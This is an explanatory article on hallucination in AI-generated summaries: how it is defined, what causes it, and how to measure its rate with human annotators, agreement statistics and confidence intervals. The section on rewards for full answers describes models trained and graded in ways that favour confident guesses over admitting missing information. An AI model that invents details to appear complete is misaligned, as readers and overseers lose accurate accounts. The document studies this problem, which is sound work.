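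Ding and colleagues replace the vague labels with definitions based on entailment. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge, s is a sentence and ⊨ means "entails", the main ones are:

- supported: D ⊨ s
- contradicting: D ⊨ not s
- out-dependent: D does not entail s, but D and E together do
- fabricated: s does not contradict D, and neither D alone nor D with E entails it

A sentence is ambiguous if it has two readings that lead to different labels. It is out-dependent if a reliable outside source supports it, and the annotators had to supply a link to that source. Many out-dependent sentences would be labelled benign under the other scheme, which uses a different test.

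The scheme was applied to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of *FaithBench* passages, including added summaries by newer models. Of these sentences, 74% were supported, about 15% contradicted the passage or were fabricated, 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

In the newer collection, only 3% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's sentences were contradicting or fabricated, whereas the earlier study found unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries. Counting sentences instead of summaries explains only part of the gap. The newer summaries average about five sentences, so a 3% error rate would affect roughly 15% of them at most. The choice of passages and the stricter definitions probably account for much of the rest.

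Even with clear definitions, people can still disagree about attribution. Ding and colleagues treat quotations from a named source as reliable, so a summary may state their content as fact. If the source is anonymous, the summary has to convey some uncertainty. Under this rule, a summary could state the senator's opinion about TikTok without attributing it to the senator, which Hagar and colleagues count as a hallucination. For news, Hagar and colleagues' rule is better because readers need to know whose opinion they are reading.

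### Four hard cases from the notice

The notice doesn't establish that "Buses normally cross Mill Lane bridge", although the inference seems obvious because the buses need another route while the bridge is shut. The notice would be equally accurate if they normally passed under the bridge and the repairs blocked the road below. Ramprasad and colleagues call this kind of guess a circumstantial inference. In one of their examples, two people discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, compared with 1% of BART's. Ramprasad and colleagues consider many of them reasonable in casual conversation, where people leave out what they both know. They are more worried about inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar when summarising a medical appointment. Under a strict rule,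 the claim about the buses is an extrinsic hallucination, though a minor one.

Ding and colleagues would classify the bridge's date of 1887, a true fact that is not in the notice, as out-dependent. Whether it is a hallucination still depends on what the prompt allows.

Whether a rounded figure counts as a hallucination depends on its wording. Ding and colleagues' prompt for a model judging summaries allows wording that is weaker or less certain than the source, but not wording that is stronger or more certain. By that standard, "about £400,000" is acceptable, while "exactly £400,000" is an intrinsic hallucination. "More than £400,000" follows from the notice, so it is acceptable even without this rule.

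The fourth case is "The bridge will close for repairs." The notice announces a closure and then gives the cost of repairs, without a "because" between them. Ding and colleagues count knowledge of how people use language as part of the document, so this claim is supported. It helps to ask whether the notice would mislead an ordinary reader if the claim were false. Here it would, because anyone would take the repairs to be the reason for the closure. "The bridge will close because it is unsafe" fails this test, since the repairs could be routine.

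### A strict rule or a lenient one

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the two rules formally. Under the strict rule, a text is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the lenient rule, it is hallucinated if it contains at least one specific factual claim that is untrue, or at least one claim that contradicts the reference. The rules give different answers when a text adds something true that isn't in the reference.

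Valjakka and colleagues compared the strict and lenient rules on 900 answers to general questions, which people had labelled by the lenient rule. With a prompt based on the strict rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the human annotator had accepted. With a lenient prompt it flagged only 76, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. The reference answers were very short, so a good answer would often go beyond them. Valjakka and colleagues say the strict rule may be the right one for summaries, where the source is supposed to contain everything the summary says.

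The argument for leniency is that readers benefit from many additions, such as explanations in medical leaflets. A strict hallucination rate counts these additions along with invented quotations, so a model can look unreliable because it adds helpful information.

However, a lenient rule requires the checker to verify each addition. In the Fernby example, that means calling the council to ask how old the bridge is. The model doesn't indicate which additions came from sound knowledge and which are guesses, and a reader who sees only the article can't tell. A strict rule needs only the source, and it is the safer choice for news, medical records and legal summaries.

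A checker can record whether the source supports a claim separately from whether the addition is true or permitted, so that hallucinations can be counted either way. Ding and colleagues labelled about 6% of GPT-5's sentences as contradicting or fabricated and another 16% as out-dependent or ambiguous. Its hallucination rate per sentence is about 6% if only the first group counts, and up to 22% if every sentence without clear support in the document counts.

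## Why models add or distort content

The Fernby notice gives no reason for the closure, but a model can assign high probability to a sentence about cracks in the arches. Researchers have proposed several causes for such additions, and more than one may contribute to the same sentence.

The evidence for these causes varies in strength. In an intervention, researchers change one thing, such as the training examples, and see whether the hallucinations change. A correlation is weaker evidence because it only shows that two things occur together, and something else may explain both.

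| Cause | Possible result in Fernby | Tasks most affected | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples say more than their sources | The bridge's age | Summarising, data-to-text | Intervention |
| Learned knowledge competes with the source | "Six months" for "six weeks" | Any task with a surprising source | Intervention, mostly in question answering |
| The genre has expected parts | The spokesman's apology | News articles, letters to patients | Examples |
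| The requested length exceeds the material | The cracks in the arches | Summary expansion | Correlation |
| The model builds on its own earlier text | A September reopening, after "six months" | Long summaries and articles | Correlation and a partial intervention |
| Training and grading reward full answers | A guessed reason for the closure | Any task with missing information | Theoretical argument |

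### Training examples that say more than their sources

Developers can train a model for a task on sources paired with texts that people wrote from them. Training raises the probability of every token in the human texts, including tokens that their sources don't support. If the human texts often add a year or a first name, the model learns to do the same. It doesn't have the notes that the writers took those details from, so the ones it adds may be wrong.

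Ji and colleagues call this mismatch source-reference divergence and consider it the main data-related cause of hallucination. It often results from how researchers collect examples. In the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues studied, the "summary" of each article is the journalist's introductory sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. All three annotators marked unsupported words in 76.9% of these human-written summaries. For the four systems trained on the collection, the figure was between 73.1% and 79.3%. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

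Data-to-text collections have the same problem. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) shows a table whose human-written description includes the phrases "scrolling performer" and "fun game", although the table contains neither fact. Such mismatches are hard to avoid because the tables and texts often come from different sources, and the texts tend to be more general than the data.

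The similar rates for journalists and systems don't prove that the training pairs caused the errors. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) changed the pairs to test this. They took 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home and used one section of each patient's record as the source. Two medical students found 286 hallucinations in the doctors' summaries. Most of these weren't medical errors, since a doctor may know things that are elsewhere in the record or that nobody wrote down.

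The researchers then removed or replaced the unsupported statements. They trained one copy of the model Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones, and had both write summaries for 20 other patients. The first copy averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary and the second 1.55. Both copies left out about the same number of key facts, so the second didn't improve simply by including less. In one summary, the first copy told a patient to increase her dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the source didn't mention.

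Examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary when its prompt included five of the original pairs, 0.40 with five cleaned pairs and 0.45 with no examples. With only 20 patients, these differences are too small to rely on. Still, an editor who uses old press notices and the resulting articles as examples in a prompt should check whether reporters added quotations from phone calls that weren't in the notices.

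### Competition between the source and learned knowledge

A model's probabilities depend on both the source and what the model learned in training. One way to separate the two is to compare the probability of a token with and without the source in the prompt. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, start from this score:

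score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source and yₜ is the next token. The score is positive if the source makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

| Text so far | Next word | Without the notice | With the notice | Score |
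|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close for six | weeks | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| The bridge will close for six | months | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| "We are sorry for the | disruption | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the notice outweighs the model's general tendency to predict that bridges close for months. In the third row, the notice has no effect, and "disruption" is a likely word only because councils often apologise for it.

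A model can also use familiar wording when the source says something different. In an example from Chae and colleagues, an official at the Scottish Chambers of Commerce says that many Scottish businesses "will have a successful 2017". One summary reports that the organisation "has issued a warning about the outlook for the economy". The word "warning" is common in economic news. The system that produced this summary already penalised words that would have been likely even without the source, but it didn't take the topic into account.

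To correct for typical wording, Chae and colleagues compared each token's probability with its probability given only the topic. This raised an automatic faithfulness score from 60.0 to 60.8 out of 100. The gain was small, so either typical wording causes few of the errors or the correction catches few of them.

The weight of familiar wording depends partly on how much the context reveals. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the simplest kind of learned expectation, the frequency of each word in the training data. They express the probability of the next word, w, as

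p(w | context) ∝ f(w)^λ × L(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", f(w) is the word's frequency, L(w) is its support from the context, and λ is the weight that frequency receives. Suppose "Street" is ten times as common as "Lane", and the context favours "Lane" by four to one after the word "Mill". If λ is 1, "Street" wins by 10 to 4. If λ is 0.5, the frequency advantage shrinks to √10, or about 3.2, and "Lane" wins.

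λ started high in Wikipedia passages and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. When they switched to a different article partway through, λ rose again before falling. They also changed λ directly in a small Llama model. Lowering it could improve the model's answers to maths problems and raising it made them worse, so λ affects the output. They didn't test this on summaries.

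Models can also replace what the source says with facts they learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one that sometimes contained an altered answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the unaltered document gave that dose, and to 45 mg when an altered version did, but it went back to 20 mg when the altered dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

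In general, the further an altered answer was from the truth, the less likely the models were to adopt it. They were also less likely to adopt the document's answer when they gave their own a high probability. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer only 4% to 7% of the time. Models therefore usually follow a correct source, at least in short answers. The risk of distortion is greatest when the source contains something surprising, such as an unusually low repair cost, which the model may replace with a more typical figure.

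All six models are now old, but later work has similar findings. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones that have the same structure, and reports that models perform worse on the fictitious ones. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often fall back on learned knowledge when a prompt asks them to reason from a premise that contradicts it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) identifies a single direction in a model's internal state that controls whether it follows the context or its learned knowledge.

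A model's learned knowledge is least reliable for the kind of local detail it might add to a Fernby article. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that basic training leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the training data contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The year a village bridge opened is a similar kind of fact.

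### Parts that the genre expects

A local news report about a closure usually gives a reason and quotes an official. A model trained on many such reports will give an opening quotation mark a high probability once the article has covered the main facts. If the program picks that token, a quotation has to follow, but the Fernby notice doesn't contain one.

Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which summarisers followed a template for each topic and filled it with words common in that template. Medical writing follows similar templates. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that radiologists' reports often compare a scan with earlier ones, but many collections of scans don't include the earlier images. A model trained on those reports can learn to mention comparisons it can't make.

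Models may add content because it is typical of the genre. Letters to patients, for example, usually end with advice. In the metformin dose example, both copies of Llama 2 also told the patient to keep taking antibiotics at home, which the source didn't support. Cleaning the training summaries had not removed this error. Hegselmann and colleagues note that such advice is reasonable and common in patient summaries, which also makes the error hard to spot. Genre may also explain why the tools Hagar and colleagues tested described documents as "written for a general audience", since descriptions of documents often name the intended readers.

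These examples fit the explanation but don't test it. A direct test would be to ask a model to write a news article, a poster and a text message from the same notice, then count the invented reasons and quotations in each. If the explanation is right, the article should contain the most inventions.

### More words than the source can supply

When a prompt asks for 400 words, the model is unlikely to stop after 50, even if it has run out of facts. Repetition is rare in published news, so the model may be less likely to repeat itself than to add an invented detail such as the cracks, which reads more naturally.

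*FaithBench* provides some support for this. For most models, the share of summaries with unwanted hallucinations fell as the passages got longer. In a sample of the hallucinations on short passages, the models had often added information that was missing from the source. But this link with length is only a correlation, because the study didn't test the effect of shortening a passage. It also included very few passages of more than 400 words.

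Length can also lead to hallucination when the source has plenty of material. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had models summarise documents of up to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were at most 30% of the length of the document, so the document had enough material to fill them. Even so, the later parts of the summaries tended to be less well supported by the document.

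### Errors in the later parts of a text

One wrong word can lead to more errors because each new token depends on the text so far. For example, a model summarising a notice about a bridge closing in March might get the duration wrong and write "The bridge will close for six months". It is then likely to add that the bridge will reopen in September, which follows from the first sentence but contradicts the notice. A checker would count two hallucinations, although the first caused the second.

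Yang and colleagues measured where in a summary the source's support weakens. They split each sentence into claims and used a program to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source entailed each claim. Then they divided each summary into five equal parts. For Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the average scores from the first part to the last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The model's scores also fell towards the end of its summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

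Two other models also scored worse towards the end of their summaries, but Mistral 7B's scores mostly stayed level or rose. Human-written summaries of news articles scored lower in the middle and recovered by the end. The scoring method may exaggerate the drop because it compares each claim with one source sentence at a time. A closing sentence that combines several parts of the document could score low even if it is faithful.

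The researchers suggest that as the output grows, a model relies more on its own text and less on the source. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, while Mistral treated the three about equally. This evidence is correlational and comes from a handful of models.

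With 7,000-token sources, the last of the five parts of Llama's summaries scored 10.3 points (out of 100) below the average of the other four. Summarising the document in chunks and merging the results reduced this gap to 2.0 points. A decoding method that gives the source more weight improved the earlier parts but left the last part at 0.64, so relying more on the source may not be enough to prevent the drop.

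Working in chunks shortens both the source and the output at each step, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. It also doesn't show that early errors cause later ones. Researchers could test this by inserting an error near the start of a summary and comparing the model's continuation with its continuation of a correct version.

### Rewards for a full answer

After basic training, developers train models further by scoring their outputs, and they compare models on public tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these practices encourage guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly guessing the reason for the bridge closure. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "The notice gives no reason" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so admitting the gap scores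 better.

A test can deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than t. If t is 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that such a reply could get fewer points than a fair answer with some hallucinations. Human ratings may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models trained on their ratings inherit this preference. (A reward model is a program that scores outputs during training.)

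In a writing task, the equivalent of "I don't know" is a shorter article or a note about the missing information. A test that checks only the word count would pass a 400-word article full of invented details and fail an accurate 60-word one. Someone who rates the Fernby articles without seeing the notice might also prefer the one with a quotation.

The argument that models hallucinate because grading rewards guessing is theoretical, and it was made for questions with right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues extend it to models that search for documents, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. But they didn't test whether training a summariser under a different grading system changes how often it hallucinates. They also acknowledge that further training reduces some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions.

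### Signs of source use inside the model

Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it is using the source. Many small components called attention heads compute the model's attention, and some, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying information from the prompt.

In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), Huang, Feng and colleagues switched off up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 models that were writing paragraph-length answers from documents. The more of these heads they switched off, the less faithful the answers became. Switching off other heads at random had no significant effect. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that models without retrieval heads lose track of names, format requirements or their own reasoning partway through a text.

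The errors that Huang and colleagues induced resembled the models' ordinary ones. Ordinary hallucinations may plausibly occur, then, when retrieval heads contribute too little, but the intervention shows only that faithful answers depend on those heads.

Other components, called feed-forward layers, store much of what a model learned in training. *ParamMute* (2025) looks at whether activity in these layers correlates with unfaithful output, and proposes suppressing the layers most associated with unfaithfulness. *InterpDetect* (2025) describes a similar account, in which later feed-forward layers contribute too much learned knowledge while attention gives too little weight to the supplied documents. Both fit the idea that learned knowledge competes with the source.

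Attention is a better sign of some errors than of others. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, first studied machine translation. When a translation was unrelated to the original sentence, the model's attention tended to stay fixed on one position in that sentence. A detector based on this pattern scored 0.957, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

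For summaries, a related detector measures how concentrated the model's attention is. Its balanced accuracy was only about 57%, where 50% is chance, compared with 70% and 74% for a program trained to check claims against sources. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate them. For example, a model could focus on "Buses will use Station Road" while writing "Buses will avoid Station Road".

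The results also depend on the model. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention to score how well each sentence of a clinical summary is grounded in the source. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, these scores rated 0.77 at detecting hallucinations for a model with medical training but only 0.59 for a general-purpose one. Most users of commercial models can't see the attention weights this method needs.

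### Rewording and copying

A model that copies "for six weeks" from the notice keeps the meaning. If it rewords the phrase, it might write the correct "until mid-April" or the incorrect "throughout the spring". Rewording gives learned expectations more chances to affect the text, and combining sentences creates new relations between facts.

Copying whole sentences avoids most of these errors but makes poor summaries. Chae and colleagues tested this by using a random sentence from each BBC article as its summary. These sentences scored 97.6 out of 100 for faithfulness, compared with 60.0 for an ordinary summariser. However, they scored only 11.1 for overlap with the journalists' summaries, compared with 35.9 for the ordinary summariser.

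Copying single words protects much less against hallucination. One of the systems that Maynez and colleagues studied could copy words directly from the article, and it had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination, at 63.3% of its summaries. But 19.9% of its summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations, slightly more than for the other three systems, although those differences weren't statistically significant.

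Models may also use different parts to reword text than to copy it exactly. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) builds on evidence that some attention heads copy exact tokens, while others copy whole words as concepts for tasks such as translation and paraphrase. It tests whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person. Switching off just 11 of the concept-copying heads reduced the accuracy of two models to 16%. The experiments don't measure errors in paraphrased summaries.

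An older study, *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), links copying to fewer hallucinations. It compared models with pruned versions, which had up to half of their internal numbers removed so that they would need less computing power to run. For 100 news articles, human judges decided which of two summaries contained more hallucinations. They chose the original Llama 2 7B's summary 31 times and the pruned version's 14 times. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 12 and 10.

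Summaries from the heavily pruned models also shared more wording with the source. Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes learned knowledge and so forces the models to rely more on the document. They varied the pruning experimentally, but their evidence for this explanation is correlations between shared wording and automatic estimates of hallucination. The explanation also doesn't fit all of their results. As they pruned the Llama 2 models more heavily, the estimated risk of hallucination fell steadily, but the shared wording decreased until they had removed about 30% of the weights, and then increased.

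The pruned models' summaries also left out more. The judges said the pruned Llama 2 omitted more crucial information in 18 cases, compared with 5 for the original. For Mistral, the figures were 13 and 9.

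## Measuring a hallucination rate with human readers

Suppose a newspaper wants to know how often a model adds or distorts facts when it summarises council notices like Fernby's. The most direct method is to have people compare a sample of the summaries with the notices. Programs can do some of this work, but researchers need human labels to test the programs. The steps are:

1. Draw a random sample of the sources that the model will have to work from.
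2. Fix the model version, prompt and settings, and generate an output for each source.
3. Choose the unit to count: outputs, sentences, claims or marked spans of words.
4. Write guidelines that define a hallucination and give examples.
5. Train the readers on texts outside the sample.
6. Have two or more readers judge each text without seeing each other's labels.
7. Settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
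8. Report the rate with its unit and its uncertainty.

### The sample and the settings

A rate applies only to the kind of source in the sample. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. AI reviewers checked 565 notes for errors, including omissions as well as hallucinations, and clinicians checked some of the findings. Overall, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error, but the rate was 43.4% for one collection of recorded consultations and 13.5% for a set of invented ones. A different mix of consultations would therefore have changed the overall rate.

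The prompt can matter just as much. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on the same kind of task in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A workflow that first extracted a list of facts produced 54 of the 191, while one of the ordinary prompts produced nine, so the 1.47% average describes neither well.

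Generating several outputs from each source and averaging their scores makes the results vary less without changing how the model writes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose because that changes the behaviour under test.

### How the unit changes the rate

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The lowest figure matches the rate from Asgari and colleagues, which is the share of sentences with a hallucination. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, so the share of notes with a hallucination must be much higher.

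If each claim has a probability p of being wrong and errors are independent, the probability that a text of n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of claims are wrong, about 10% of 10-claim texts and 45% of 60-claim texts contain at least one error. The same formula gives about 35% for the medical notes, assuming hallucinations occur independently across their sentences.

Errors tend to cluster, so fewer texts contain one than the formula predicts. Some sources are harder than others, and one mistake can lead to another. A model may also repeat a mistake. For example, if the patient's name is inaudible, a scribe might invent one and use it throughout the note.

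Fox and colleagues counted 618 findings in their 565 notes, but only 31.3% of the notes had any, and one had 18. If the findings had been spread at random, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one. Some of this clustering is an artefact, because separate searches could report the same error twice. Their lowest estimate was about 265 distinct errors, which would have affected 37% of the notes if spread at random, much closer to the actual 31.3%.

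A newspaper can use the share of summaries with an error to see how many need correcting. The share of claims that are wrong is more useful for comparing short texts with long ones. A study can report both if its readers label each claim.

### Guidelines and readers

Guidelines have to cover sentences that make no sense, as well as the disputed cases described earlier, such as true additions and rounded figures. In a pilot study for *FEQA* (2020), readers could not agree on whether "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday" was faithful. The researchers therefore changed their guidelines so that readers first decided whether a sentence was meaningful, then whether it was grammatical, and only then whether the source supported it.

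The wording of the instructions can change the result more than the choice of model does. Fox and colleagues gave one AI reviewer the same 1,295 possible errors with two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. People may not react as strongly, but readers can't judge a study's hallucination rate if its guidelines aren't published.

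Readers judge more consistently when they work with small units of text. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging 120 long summaries. Some readers gave each summary an overall score, while others labelled every clause as faithful or unfaithful. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between readers averaged 14.0 for overall scores and 7.8 for clause-based scores. Part of this improvement may come from averaging many judgements, which evens out individual slips.

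Krishna and colleagues also looked for ways to save time. When readers judged a random half of the clauses, they ranked the summaries in much the same order, but the scores varied 30% to 40% more. This shortcut is therefore safer for texts with many errors than for texts with few. Highlighting the relevant source sentences didn't help. Readers were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, and most said they had to read the whole source anyway. That is expensive for long texts. In *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries, checking the summaries of a single book took about 10 hours and cost $200 to $250.

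Readers should make their first judgements without seeing a program's suggestions. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-examined summaries where language models had disagreed with the original human labels. They mostly sided with the models, especially when the models gave reasons and marked the suspect words. The original readers may have missed subtle errors, or the models' explanations may have swayed the second readers. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem when a physician judged 29 of 30 possible errors to be genuine, including all nine that the AI reviewers had rejected. The check couldn't show whether the findings were accurate or the physician was inclined to accept them.

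### Measuring agreement

If two readers often disagree, the guidelines may be unclear or the cases may be hard. Here are two readers' labels for 100 summaries, with invented numbers:

| | Reader B: hallucinated | Reader B: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reader A: faithful | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The readers agree on 92 summaries, which sounds excellent. But most summaries are faithful, so two people who labelled 10% of them as hallucinated at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

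κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The lower figure reflects real disagreement about which summaries were hallucinated, because both readers marked only six of the 14 that at least one of them marked. *FABLES* also reports high agreement on claims (91.3%) but a lower kappa (0.621).

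Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If the readers had agreed on 46 hallucinated and 46 faithful summaries and disagreed on the other eight, four each way, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is less affected by how common hallucinations are, and is 0.90 for the table above. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian-language test set, reports an AC1 of 0.91 for its summaries, which is not comparable with a kappa of 0.91.

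Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic that works for more than two readers. It was 0.591 in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which used real conversations, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when readers labelled whole summaries of short stories for *STORYSUMM* (2024). Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83 in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), where readers had a training session and written examples. However, the researchers had inserted the hallucinations deliberately, which may have made them easier to spot.

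A study can measure agreement without labelling every answer twice. Valjakka and colleagues had one person label all 900 answers and a second person label 300 of them, which gave a kappa of 0.808. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because readers can overlook the same error. In *STORYSUMM*, every method of human checking caught the easy errors, but different methods caught different hard ones.

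### Turning several labels into one

Suppose three readers label 100 summaries. All three mark 4 summaries as hallucinated, exactly two mark another 3, and only one marks another 6. The hallucination rate is 4% if all three have to agree, 7% by majority and 13% if one reader is enough. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) instead averages the share of readers who consider each summary faithful. That method would give 8% here.

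A majority vote is a simple way to settle disagreements between readers, but the outvoted reader may have noticed something the others missed. Discussion lets that reader point to the relevant words in the source. The labels from before the discussion are still worth keeping, because agreement has to be calculated from them.

### Calculating the uncertainty

If 18 of 200 summaries contain a hallucination, the rate is 9%. Another random sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the newspaper repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. For a rate p from n summaries, the Wilson interval is

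(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.09 and n = 200, the interval runs from 5.8% to 13.8%, or about 6% to 14%. Four times as many summaries would roughly halve its width. If 72 of 800 were hallucinated, the interval would be about 7% to 11%.

Many studies use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which works poorly for small samples. If readers find no hallucinations in 20 summaries, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which would mean the model never hallucinates, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 items, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and the free software library SciPy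 can calculate either.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent. That is reasonable for one summary of each notice, but not for 2,000 claims from 200 summaries, because claims from the same summary tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the uncertainty on one reading test but increased it by only 10% on another. A common solution is the bootstrap, which involves drawing whole summaries from the sample at random, with replacement, calculating the rate of wrong claims, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates forms the interval. The bootstrap also needs a fairly large number of summaries.

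It is best to compare two prompts on the same notices. Suppose prompt A produces 18 hallucinated summaries from 200 notices and prompt B produces 9. If each prompt had a separate set of notices, the difference would be 4.5 percentage points, plus or minus 4.9, so it could be due to chance. If both prompts used the same 200 notices, and seven of those led to a hallucination with both prompts, the margin would shrink to about 3.5 points, which is enough to favour prompt B.

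None of these intervals accounts for unclear guidelines or readers' mistakes. The interval for Fox and colleagues' 31.3% was 27.0% to 35.6%, but when they changed the standard of review in a subsample, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

### The first large study

Maynez and colleagues carried out the first large human study of hallucination in summaries. They drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of XSum, the BBC collection of 226,711 articles described earlier, and collected five summaries of each, one from the journalist and four from automatic systems. Of the four systems, PtGen could copy words from the article, TConvS2S used the article's topics, and TranS2S and BertS2S were early versions of the design behind current language models. Only BertS2S was trained on other text before XSum.

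The annotators were fluent in English and had practised in two pilot studies. Three of them read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article, marked unsupported spans and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. Their agreement on word labels (kappa) was between 0.67 and 0.73.

In a second round, three annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. The percentages in the table are out of all 500 summaries from each source.

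| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

The journalists' high rate comes mostly from the outside facts in their opening sentences. Even some of their intrinsic hallucinations were harmless. For example, if an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, "President Obama" would count as an intrinsic hallucination.

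The rules for combining labels affected these results. About 1,530 of the systems' 2,000 summaries met the requirement that all three annotators agree, but 1,869 went on to the second round, presumably because at least one annotator had marked them. The rate would be 93% instead of 77% under that looser rule. The figures in the factual column may be too low because all three annotators had to find the whole summary true, so a correct added date didn't count if the summary contained another mistake.

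The unit mattered too. PtGen had fewer extrinsic spans than BertS2S, but they were longer, so more of its words were hallucinated.

All four systems are long out of date, and the percentages don't apply to current models. Researchers still use the study's categories and its method of marking spans.

### Why word overlap is a poor substitute

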